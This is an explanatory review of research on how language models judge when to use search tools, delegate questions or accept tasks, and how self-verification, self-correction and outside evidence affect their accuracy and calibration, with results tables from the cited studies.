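1. The model had no tool.
2. The model had to use the tool.
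3. The model decided for itself.

Comparing the first two runs shows whether a search would have helped:

utility(x) = score with search − score without search

The model *needs* help with question x if its score without the tool is below an acceptable level. Need limits the utility of a search, since a search can't improve a perfect answer. Even when the model needs help, the search may return nothing useful.

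In one task, the models described 500 people, places and other entities that users had mentioned in real chats, and another language model graded the descriptions. The table gives each model's score from 0 to 1 and, in brackets, the percentage of questions on which it searched. The "best in hindsight" column shows the score each model would have got by searching only where that raised its score.

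| Model | No search | Always search | Model decides | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B, instruction-tuned | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
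| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Llama always searched and Mistral never did, so neither was choosing when to search. GPT-OSS searched too rarely but chose well when to do it. Its choices raised its score by 0.11, while searching on a random 30% of questions would have raised it by about 0.05. GPT-5.5, the most capable of the seven, searched about as often as it should have, but its score was no better than without any search, and random choices would have done about as well.

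The hindsight column is a limit that no real system could reach, because it is calculated by taking the better of two results after both are known. Some of the difference between the results is luck, particularly for GPT-5.5, which the team had to run at temperature 1. Even if search made no difference on average, taking the better of two varying scores each time would raise the average. The gap between 0.85 and 0.94 therefore overstates what GPT-5.5 lost through bad choices.

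Searching can also make answers less accurate. Without search, GPT-OSS gave 150 highly factual descriptions and 350 weaker ones. When it had to search, 154 of the 350 weaker descriptions rose to a higher band of factual accuracy, but 48 of the 150 highly factual ones fell to a lower band. For 290 of the 500 entities, the band did not change.

Wu and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the activations of the six open models. The classifiers generally predicted need better than the models did when asked whether they needed help. When tool calls were limited, using them on the questions with the highest predicted need improved average performance for all six models. Classifiers trained to predict utility were unreliable. In terms of the search rule, the activations contain usable information about p but much less about q, which also depends on what the search engine will return.

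### Tool calls that don't follow the signal

The models are bad at choosing when to use a tool, even though their activations contain information about whether they need it. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, trace most of this problem to the step from that information to the decision to act. They gave four small models 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator and the 817 TruthfulQA questions with a search tool. They counted a model as needing the tool for a question if it failed at least once in ten attempts without it.

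The models' decisions about whether to call the tool didn't match whether they needed it in 26.5% to 54.0% of cases on arithmetic and 30.8% to 41.8% on TruthfulQA. The published counts also show how often each model called the tool when it needed help and when it didn't.

| Model | Arithmetic, needed | Arithmetic, not needed | TruthfulQA, needed | TruthfulQA, not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
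| Qwen3 4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the models called the tool more often when they needed it, so their choices were somewhat related to what they could do without it. But in most of them, they still didn't call it for the majority of questions where they needed it. In the eighth comparison, Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, the model used the calculator more often for problems it could already solve. No model consistently overused or underused the tool. Qwen3 8B made many unnecessary calls on arithmetic, but on TruthfulQA it missed more necessary calls than it made unnecessary ones.

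These figures overstate the problem somewhat because the definition of need is strict. A model that gets a question right nine times in ten counts as needing help, even though it should answer from memory under the payoffs above.

Linear probes could often predict from a model's activations whether it needed the tool, though less well on TruthfulQA than on arithmetic. Other probes could predict whether it was about to call the tool. In the late layers, at the last token before the response, the two kinds of probe used nearly perpendicular directions. Cheng and colleagues followed individual questions and found that most mismatches arose between the need the probe detected and the model's action, which they call a knowing-doing gap.

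The finding agrees with Wu and colleagues' need classifiers, but a probe can't establish "knowing", because the model may be unable to use the information the probe reads.

### Searching too much and too little

*MetaRAG* (2026) counts an under-search error when an agent answers although its evidence is insufficient, lacks a necessary fact, or should have prompted another search. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines the opposite error as continuing to search after the model already had the correct outcome. For some questions, the correct outcome is to abstain. No search can establish who won the 2030 World Cup or how many eggs tigers lay, and "What is the capital of Georgia?" has no single answer until the user says which Georgia they mean.

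Xie and colleagues collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, and matched the two halves for length and meaning. They tested nine models with and without a search tool. With search, the models' average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The average over both halves rose by only about three points, and the cost per correct response doubled.

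Much of the fall in abstention came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, whose rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, so search did little direct damage to abstention for most models. But it used extra resources without helping them recognise unanswerable questions. The models abstained more often when the search results included direct evidence that a question had no answer.

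For o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, the team also varied the maximum number of searches from 0 to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and levelled off at about seven. Abstention kept getting worse and the cost kept rising as the limit increased.

Training may explain part of this. Developers often train search agents with reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer, so searching carries no penalty. This makes c zero in the search rule, and the agent should search unless it is more confident in its memory than in the search. According to *SAAS* (2026), agents trained this way searched on 100% of the questions they could have answered from memory. A method that discouraged unnecessary searches cut that share to 60.6%.

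Agents can also search too little. *SciExplore* (2026) tests agents on finding and combining scientific information. GPT-5.1-search averaged fewer than two searches per question and had low success rates, while "deep research" agents with larger search budgets did better on every task. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), by contrast, the most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, made a median of 14 searches per question, and the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, made 33. An agent may keep searching because it isn't finding what it needs, so a high search count doesn't always mean the agent is being careful.

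A model can judge a source correctly and still keep using it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents rarely stop querying a source after judging its results useless. The agents have already put that judgment into words, so the problem is not a missing signal.

### Delegating a question to a teammate

Search tools complicate these tests because their results vary. A forum report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, replaces the search with a teammate of known ability. In its Delegate Game, a model first answers a set of questions so the researchers know which it gets right. It then sees a record of its teammate's right and wrong answers to other questions. For each question in the game, the model either answers or passes it to the teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible between them.

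Eight of 11 models from 2024 and 2025 improved their accuracy by delegating on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, but only two did so on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions. To test whether models were worse at judging their factual knowledge, the researchers made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. Format seemed to matter more than subject, since several models that had failed on factual questions succeeded when given options, and most did worse on science without them.

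A model can recognise its weak questions and still delegate too many of them, so accuracy depends on more than the signal. The researchers therefore also calculated the correlation between whether a model chose to answer a question and whether it had answered it correctly in the first test. For most models the correlation was positive on all four datasets, and it tended to be higher for larger or newer models, with a maximum of 0.32. Some of the correlation may come from outside cues, such as question length.

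A correlation of 0.32 is useful but modest. Suppose a model and its teammate each get half the questions right, and the model delegates half of them. With this correlation, the model would answer 66% of the questions it knows and 34% of those it doesn't. The team would get 58% right, compared with 50% for either alone and 75% with perfect delegation.

The models also set their thresholds badly. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too little. The same pattern appeared when the models could only pass instead of delegating, so misjudging the teammate doesn't explain it. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 did better than both always answering and always delegating, and only on two of the four datasets.

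### Deciding which jobs to accept

A model loses nothing by delegating to a good teammate. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested choices in which failure carried a high penalty. They first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, though most predicted which tasks they would solve better than chance. Newer and larger Llama and GPT models were not clearly better at this, but Claude models improved with general ability.

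In a second experiment, the model received nine contract offers in a row. Each accepted contract paid the model $1 if it solved the task and cost it $1 if it failed, so to maximize expected profit it should accept whenever its confidence was above 50%. The team chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while perfect choices would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered. After each accepted contract, the model was told whether it had succeeded, and the record stayed in its prompt.

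GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failing and earned about zero throughout. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, which offset its overconfidence. It was no better at telling which tasks it could solve, and its stated chances of success were still too high on average.

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether each model's choices fitted its own estimates, and found that they did after allowing for some risk aversion. On this evidence, the models' choices are sensible given their estimates, but the estimates are too high, as in the example of the model that was 95% confident and right 30% of the time.

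Cheng and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the signal is often present but models don't act on it. The difference may come from what the models were asked to write. Barkan and colleagues asked for both an estimate and a decision on each contract, so a model could keep the two consistent. The models with calculators and search tools were not asked for an estimate. A model may act consistently with an estimate it has stated but make little use of information that only a probe can read. If so, asking for an estimate before each decision would make the decisions more consistent, but they would be only as accurate as the estimates.

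Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning in these two experiments, since a reasoning model could have solved a whole task before estimating its chances. A third experiment allowed reasoning in some models. Ten models worked on 499 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. Their estimates didn't reliably improve as they worked on a problem. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, partly because their confidence also rose on problems they ended up failing. The reasoning models' estimates were no better than the other models'. An agent that misjudges its chances in this way is unlikely to stop and ask for help at the right moment.

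### Why tests reward guessing

Some of this behaviour may come from the way developers score models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A measure of output consistency would have revealed that the model was guessing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that some false statements originate when a base model learns to predict text. Producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognizing one. Under certain conditions, a base model's error rate when generating statements is roughly at least twice its error rate when judging validity on a test where half the statements are valid. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training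 text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

Post-training could teach the model to abstain in these cases, but most tests discourage it. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but an abstention could still score lower than a fair response containing false statements.

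Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An abstention still scores 0. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, answering pays when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The term −pt appears on both sides and cancels, leaving p > t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1, as in the search example, and a threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9. (At 75% the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

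Stating the threshold matters because a model can't choose how cautious to be without knowing the penalty for a wrong answer. When the instructions state a threshold t, the best policy is always to answer only if the chance of being right exceeds t. Researchers could test whether a model follows this policy by comparing its accuracy and errors at different thresholds, without asking it to rate its confidence. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to state the threshold, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test if the scores they compete on still reward guessing. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model can still gain by guessing when its search finds nothing.

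This is an argument about incentives, and the paper doesn't train a model under the new scoring. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives some evidence from training. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers often makes calibration worse and produces more wrong answers on other kinds of question. The paper's alternative has the model state a confidence along with its answer and adds a Brier score to the reward. If the model honestly states p, subtracting the expected Brier penalty leaves

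p − p(1 − p) = p²

Because p² rises with p, the model still does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely to be right. The method improved both accuracy and calibration. But p² is never negative, so the method encourages the model to guess and report an honest low confidence rather than abstain.

Neither scoring rule lets a model recognise a confident error while it is answering. A model that is 95% confident will answer at a 90% threshold, even on questions it gets right only 30% of the time. Under ordinary grading, it earns an average of 0.3 points per question for these answers, more than it would get for abstaining. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, it would lose an average of 6 points per question. That loss would show in the score and give the model's developers a strong reason to find out which questions those were.

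## Rechecking by the same model compared with checking against outside evidence

Suppose a model's answers are right 70% of the time, and a check passes 95% of the right ones. How much a pass raises the chance that an answer is right then depends on how many wrong answers the check also passes. A review prone to the same mistakes as the model might pass 80% of wrong answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it would pass 665 of the 700 right ones and 240 of the 300 wrong ones, so a pass would raise the chance of being right only to about 73%. A check that passed 10% of wrong answers would pass only 30 of the 300, and a pass would raise the chance to about 96%.

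The general rule is

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of right answers that pass) / (share of wrong answers that pass)

The odds rise by a factor of about 1.2 after the lenient review and 9.5 after the strict check. Repeating the lenient review would multiply the odds by 1.2 again only if the two verdicts were independent. If the model misses an error because it learned that error in training, it will probably miss it again, and a second review will add almost nothing. A check's value therefore depends on its independence from the error it is meant to catch. In *self-verification*, a model rechecks its own answer without new outside information, so there is reason to doubt that the check is independent.

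### Asking the same model whether its answer is right

P(True), from the 2022 experiments, is a form of self-verification. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asked whether it is worth the extra step, given that a model's output probabilities already provide a measure of confidence. Five small open models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, the science test, and TruthfulQA, the test built around misconceptions. The procedure had three steps:

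1. The model reads the question and its options, and Phalod computes the log-probability of each option's text.
2. The option with the highest average log-probability per token counts as the model's answer. Averaging stops long options from losing merely because they are long.
3. A new prompt shows the model this answer and asks whether it is correct. The probability of "True" relative to "False" is the self-verification score.

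Phalod compared this score with two measures that need no second prompt. Both compute a confidence from the options' log-probabilities, one using the average per token and the other using the sum. The table gives AUROCs.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Average | Sum | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Qwen2.5 7B | 60.2% | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| Science | Phi-2 | 53.4% | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
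| Science | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.2% | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 |
| Science | TinyLlama 1.1B | 27.9% | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 |
| Science | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 27.8% | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| Misconceptions | Qwen2.5 7B | 52.9% | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Misconceptions | Phi-2 | 46.8% | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| Misconceptions | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43.9% | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Misconceptions | TinyLlama 1.1B | 26.5% | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
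| Misconceptions | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 40.1% | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

On science questions, self-verification worked well for the three models with a fair amount of scientific knowledge. A user of Qwen 7B who accepted a 10% error rate could keep 46% of its answers using self-verification, 33% using the sum, and less than 1% using the average. The average is a weak baseline, though, since it does little better than guessing.

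The comparison with the sum is slightly uneven, because summing and averaging can select different answers, and Phalod scored each measure on its own answers. For Phi-2, self-verification had the higher AUROC, but a user who could tolerate a 20% error rate could keep 41% of answers with the sum and only 32% with self-verification, probably because the answers selected by the sum were right more often.

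On misconceptions, the sum beat self-verification for all five models. TinyLlama's AUROC of 0.363 means it usually rated its wrong answers as more likely to be true than its right ones. A model would produce this pattern if the misconception that led it to choose an answer also led it to approve that answer on review. But the two tests differ in other ways, and Phalod offers this explanation only as an interpretation. The wording of the check also mattered more here. A different opening sentence raised Qwen 1.5B's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620, while on science questions no model's score moved by more than 0.026.

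The larger of the two Qwen models scored higher on self-verification in science, at 0.886 compared with 0.765, although the average measure was the same for both. This agrees with the earlier evidence that larger models are better judges of a proposed answer. The largest model tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, was a poor judge, but this is weak evidence about reasoning models because it answered the science questions barely better than chance and had to give its verdict in one token, with no opportunity to reason.

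Qwen 7B's self-verification scores on science were useful for ranking answers but misleading as probabilities. Their calibration error was 0.239, worse than the 0.166 for the average measure.

### Revising without new information

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were current at the time, could find better answers by reviewing their own. The models answered a question, reviewed their answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process once the answer was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers on school word problems (GSM8k), everyday reasoning (CommonSenseQA) and questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA).

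| Model | Questions | First answer | Revised, with answer key | Revised, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8k | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8k | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

In this controlled comparison, revision helped with outside feedback and hurt without it. But the feedback came from an answer key, which is a better check than any ordinary tool because it is always right. The process also stopped once the answer was right, so revision with the key could not lower the score.

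Some of the gain with the answer key also required no skill at correcting mistakes. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model told that its first choice was wrong has four left. Guessing among those four, and then among the remaining three if that guess was wrong, would find the right answer half the time. GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first, so guessing alone would have brought it to 87.9% accuracy, close to the 89.7% it reached.

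Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning, and suggest that asking a model to review an answer can lead it to change that answer. On CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options tend to sound relevant, a single round of review cut GPT-3.5's accuracy to 38.1%.

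Having several copies of a model criticise each other did not solve the problem. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated GSM8k problems, producing nine responses per problem, they answered 83.0% correctly. Taking the most common answer among nine separate responses gave 88.2%. A vote removes mistakes that vary from sample to sample, but not those the model makes nearly every time.

Huang and colleagues traced another reported success of self-correction to the prompts. The review prompt for a writing task contained instructions that the original request lacked. When they added those instructions to the original request, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

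### Doubt during reasoning

Reasoning models often revise their work before they give an answer. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, had GPT-5 read solutions to mathematics problems and pick out those in which a model took a wrong path, noticed, and still reached the right answer. Six models without reasoning training each did this in 10 to 44 of 4,800 solutions, while four reasoning models each did it in 622 to 755. The base version of Qwen3 8B had 22 such solutions and the reasoning version had 755, so the difference came from training rather than model scale.

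Most of these corrections followed a visible problem, such as a contradiction or an impossible result. But in 22% to 35% of the reasoning models' corrections, the model questioned a step when nothing had visibly gone wrong, often starting with "Wait". Kim and colleagues consider this important because many failed solutions go wrong early and never produce a visible contradiction.

The doubts were usually mistaken. GPT-5 examined 80 solutions from each reasoning model and judged whether the model was on a wrong path when it expressed doubt. On average, GPT-5 judged the path wrong in only 24.4% of cases. This share ranged from 37.3% for the 7B DeepSeek model to 15.8% for Qwen3 14B, and in both families it was lower for the larger model.

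These percentages don't show whether a model is more likely to be wrong when it expresses doubt. If a model is on a wrong path at a quarter of all points in its reasoning, doubts raised at random would also be justified a quarter of the time. Larger models go wrong less often, which by itself would lower the percentage of justified doubts. Testing whether doubt is an uncertainty signal would require knowing how often the models were on a wrong path when they expressed no doubt.

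Even random doubt can be useful in mathematics if it leads to a good recheck. A model can substitute its solution back into the equation or solve the problem by another method, and it is unlikely to repeat an arithmetic slip from the first attempt. The recheck is therefore partly independent of the original error, even though the same model does both. This doesn't work for a fact such as a birthday, because a model that misremembers it has no second method to try.

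Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of expressing doubt directly. They cut off failed solutions by two Qwen3 base models at various points and had the model continue either normally or after a short phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" With the phrase, around 15% of the failed solutions reached the right answer. Without it, solutions cut off 90% of the way through almost never did.

The experiment added the phrase only to solutions that an answer key had shown to be wrong. Huang and colleagues' version with the answer key had the same advantage. Someone without the key would have to add the phrase to correct solutions too, and the 2023 results suggest that this could make some of them wrong.

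Models performed worse when they were kept from expressing doubt in their reasoning. When the team blocked nine words, including "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps", performance fell by around 10%, although the models sometimes switched to phrases such as "hold on". The team also fine-tuned models on 800 correct solutions that the models had written under an instruction to express no doubt. The 32B DeepSeek model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, or from 24 of the 30 problems to 13. Expressing doubt evidently helps these models, even though most of their individual doubts are unjustified.

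Kim and colleagues offer a proof that occasional doubt is enough to bring a model to an answer. They assume that each expression of doubt reduces the entropy of the model's predictions about the answer by at least δ on average, and that one occurs with probability at least ρ at each step. Starting from an entropy of H₀, the expected number of steps to reach a lower level η is then at most

(H₀ − η) / (ρδ)

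If entropy starts at 3 bits, the target is 0.5 bits, and doubt occurs at 1% of steps and reduces entropy by 0.1 bits each time, the limit is 2.5/0.001, or 2,500 steps. But this entropy measures uncertainty in the model's own predictions, so it falls to zero when the model becomes certain of anything, right or wrong. The proof shows that the model settles on an answer. The only reason to expect the answer to be true is the assumption that doubt brings in useful information.

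Kim and colleagues' extension to models with tools makes the limit of rechecking clearer. A token the model writes depends only on the text so far and the model's parameters. An outside observation also depends on the true answer, so it can add information that was in neither the text nor the parameters. Reasoning can work out consequences of what a model has already learned, which is often what a mathematics problem requires, but it can't supply a missing fact. Kim and colleagues suggest that doubt has a smaller role in a model with tools, where it mainly prompts the model to seek outside evidence.

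### Proposing, testing and revising

An external check usually works as a loop:

1. The model proposes something that a tool can test, such as a program.
2. The tool runs the test and returns the result as text, for example an error message with a line number.
3. The model reads the result and revises its proposal.
4. The loop ends when the proposal passes or the model runs out of attempts.

Tools differ in how much they can verify. A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so barring bugs, it accepts no invalid proof. But it doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what the person asking meant, so a valid proof can still answer the wrong question. Tests of a program are weaker because they cover only some inputs, and a faulty program can pass them all. A search engine only returns documents, and the model has to judge whether they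 support its answer.

A weak test is more of a problem when a model keeps trying until something passes. Suppose each attempt at a program has a 30% chance of being right, and the tests pass every right program and 10% of wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 30% chance of producing a right program that passes and a 7% chance of producing a wrong one that passes, so 81% of accepted programs are right. On a harder task, where only 5% of attempts are right, the model will still nearly always get a pass if it has enough attempts, but only 34% of accepted programs will be right. If no wrong program could pass the tests, every accepted program would be right on both tasks.

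The model also needs some skill to use a tool. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, gave Qwen2.5 3B a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, and tested it on the MATH-500 math problems. Without training to use the interpreter, the model's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 48.6%. After reinforcement learning with the tool, accuracy was 77.0%, though that gain combines the effects of the tool and the training.

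### Whether outside evidence also repairs confidence

An agent that looks things up should be right more often, but its confidence may rise faster than its accuracy. According to Xuan and colleagues, benchmarks of web-searching agents, including OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025), consistently show higher calibration error for agents with tools than for models without them.

In their own pilot study, they tested whether this depends on the tool. They compared Qwen2.5 3B without tools, with a tool but no special training, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. To isolate the effect on confidence, they looked only at questions that the model got wrong in all three settings. The table shows its average stated confidence in those answers.

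| Tool | Questions | No tool | Tool, untrained | Tool, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Natural Questions | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Search | HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Code interpreter | AIME 2024 | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Code interpreter | AIME 2025 | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| Code interpreter | MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this difference to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. The model may then become more confident simply because it searched, especially if the retrieved text shares words with the question.

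The explanation is plausible, but the table supports it less clearly than the paper suggests. With an untrained model, confidence was almost the same for both tools, between 0.90 and 0.92 on all five sets. It rose on factual questions and fell in mathematics because the model had started out more confident in mathematics. Confidence differs clearly between the tools only after training, and the two agents also had different training methods and tasks. Isolating the effect of the tool would require using both tools on the same questions. Even the lowest confidence in the table, 0.859, is very high for answers that were all wrong.

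Larger commercial models also gain more in accuracy than in calibration. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested four of them with their built-in web search, in runs dated August 2026. It used two sets of questions, 783 about facts from before the models' training ended and 288 whose answers had changed since then. Each model could search up to twice. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, search allowed | Changed facts, search allowed |
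|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5 | 90.7 | 71.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 | 86.8 | 66.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3 | 84.6 | 68.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4 | 74.7 | 60.8 |

Search corrected many answers, but Kale reports that it made confidence less well calibrated on the older facts. GPT-5 was right 90.7% of the time with search, so overconfidence could account for at most 9.3 percentage points of calibration error, even if the model had given every answer 100% confidence. Any error beyond that would have to come from too little confidence in right answers.

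On the changed facts, a separate pipeline built on Google Search raised accuracy to between 85% and 91%, so the right information was usually available. Kale attributes most failures to poor queries and poorly chosen sources, rather than to misreading the search results. When the first search failed, a second rarely helped. On the older facts, GPT-5-mini was right 86% of the time after one search and 65% after two, although the questions that led to a second search were probably harder.

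On harder search tasks, a model's stated confidence can be far too high even after it has searched, but still be useful for ranking its answers. *BrowseConf* (2025) reports that when web agents stated 90% to 94% confidence on BrowseComp questions, the best agent was right only 53% of the time. But answers with less than 70% confidence were almost never right, and those with more than 95% were right more than twice as often as average.

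Better evidence sometimes also improves calibration. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) compares agents using simple keyword search with the same agents using a stronger search method.

| Model | Accuracy, keyword | Accuracy, stronger | Calibration error, keyword | Calibration error, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 69.0% | 54.7% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 12.6% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 13.5% | 9.1% |

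Accuracy rose for all three models, but o3's calibration got worse. Calibration depended far more on the model than on the search method, since GPT-4.1's calibration error was several times that of the two reasoning models in every case. Every condition included search, so the comparison can't show whether searching helped or harmed.

Other evidence is also mixed. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, found that search sometimes made their forecasts worse, but it cites work by Lacombe and colleagues (2025) in which search improved calibration on general questions. *DualStake* (2026) notes that researchers have studied calibration relatively little in agents that search over many rounds. On present evidence, good outside information reliably improves answers, but it may not improve calibration.

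Training can improve calibration. Xuan and colleagues first tried the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which has an expected value of p² when a model with probability p of being right reports p as its confidence. At p = 0.2, the expected reward is only 0.04, compared with 0 for a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence, so the model gains little by trying hard questions. On a checked subset of SimpleQA, this reward cut the 3B search agent's calibration error from 0.610 to 0.027, but its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 21.2%.

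Their alternative always pays at least a full point for a right answer. For stated confidence c, the reward is

1 + β₁(1 − (1 − c)²) if the answer is right

−β₂c² if the answer is wrong

If both weights equal β, the model does best by stating c = p, and its expected reward is then p + βp². With β = 1 and p = 0.2, that is 0.24 instead of 0.04, so hard questions are worth attempting. The agent trained this way had a calibration error of 0.192, an accuracy of 36.6% and an AUROC of 0.763, up from 0.702. As with the probes and P(IK), the improvement depended on training answers that someone had already marked.

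### When the supplied text is wrong

A search can also return false information. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, studied how this affects a model's uncertainty signal. They asked three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions with no supplied text, with a correct passage, and with a misleading one written by GPT-4.1 mini. Each model answered every question 15 times in each condition. They classed the answers to a question as mostly right if more than 60% were right, and mostly wrong if fewer than 40% were.

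They measured uncertainty from the *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. For the K highest-scoring tokens, with logits a₁ to a_K,

epistemic uncertainty = K / Σ(aₖ + 1)

High logits count as strong evidence, so they lower the uncertainty estimate. The team compared how this estimate changed at the most confident tokens of each response, on questions where the supplied text had changed the outcome. Uncertainty fell, as it should, when a correct passage turned mostly wrong answers into mostly right ones. When a misleading passage turned mostly right answers into mostly wrong ones, uncertainty should have risen because the passage conflicted with what the model had learned. Instead, it generally fell or became more concentrated at low values, most strongly in Gemma 3 12B.

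In the toy experiment by Ahdritz and colleagues, a model adopted false answers when it lacked the true one. Here, the misleading text led models to give confident wrong answers to questions they had usually answered correctly on their own. A system that searched again only when uncertainty was high would therefore have stopped searching.

The result is less alarming because the prompt told models that were given a passage to use only the sources provided. A model that followed this instruction would be right to have little doubt about what the passage said, even if the passage was false. Its low uncertainty would then be about a different question from the one the researchers marked.

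The measure is also sensitive to changes unrelated to doubt. Logits of 20 and 18 give an uncertainty of 2/40, or 0.050. Adding 10 to both doesn't change the probabilities of the two tokens, but it lowers the uncertainty to 2/60, or 0.033. The conditions with a passage used a longer and different prompt, which could shift all the logits. Since uncertainty tended to fall with both kinds of passage, some of the fall may come from the change in prompt rather than the evidence in it.

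Zhou and colleagues also trained probes to detect unreliable answers, and these usually did better than P(True) or the probability of the answer. For Qwen2.5 7B on TruthfulQA, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.794, compared with 0.537 for P(True). But the models in this comparison answered without supplied passages, so the result doesn't show that a probe would detect an unreliable answer based on a false passage.

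### Reading about the world and observing an outcome

Search results aren't always independent of a model's errors, even though they come from outside the model. A model learns much of what it knows from web pages, which are also what a search engine returns. If a false claim is common enough online for a model to learn it, a search is likely to find it too. Ten pages that copied the claim from one source provide little more evidence than one page. In the opening example, a search that returned supporting text for 80% of the model's wrong answers would be as weak a check as the lenient review.

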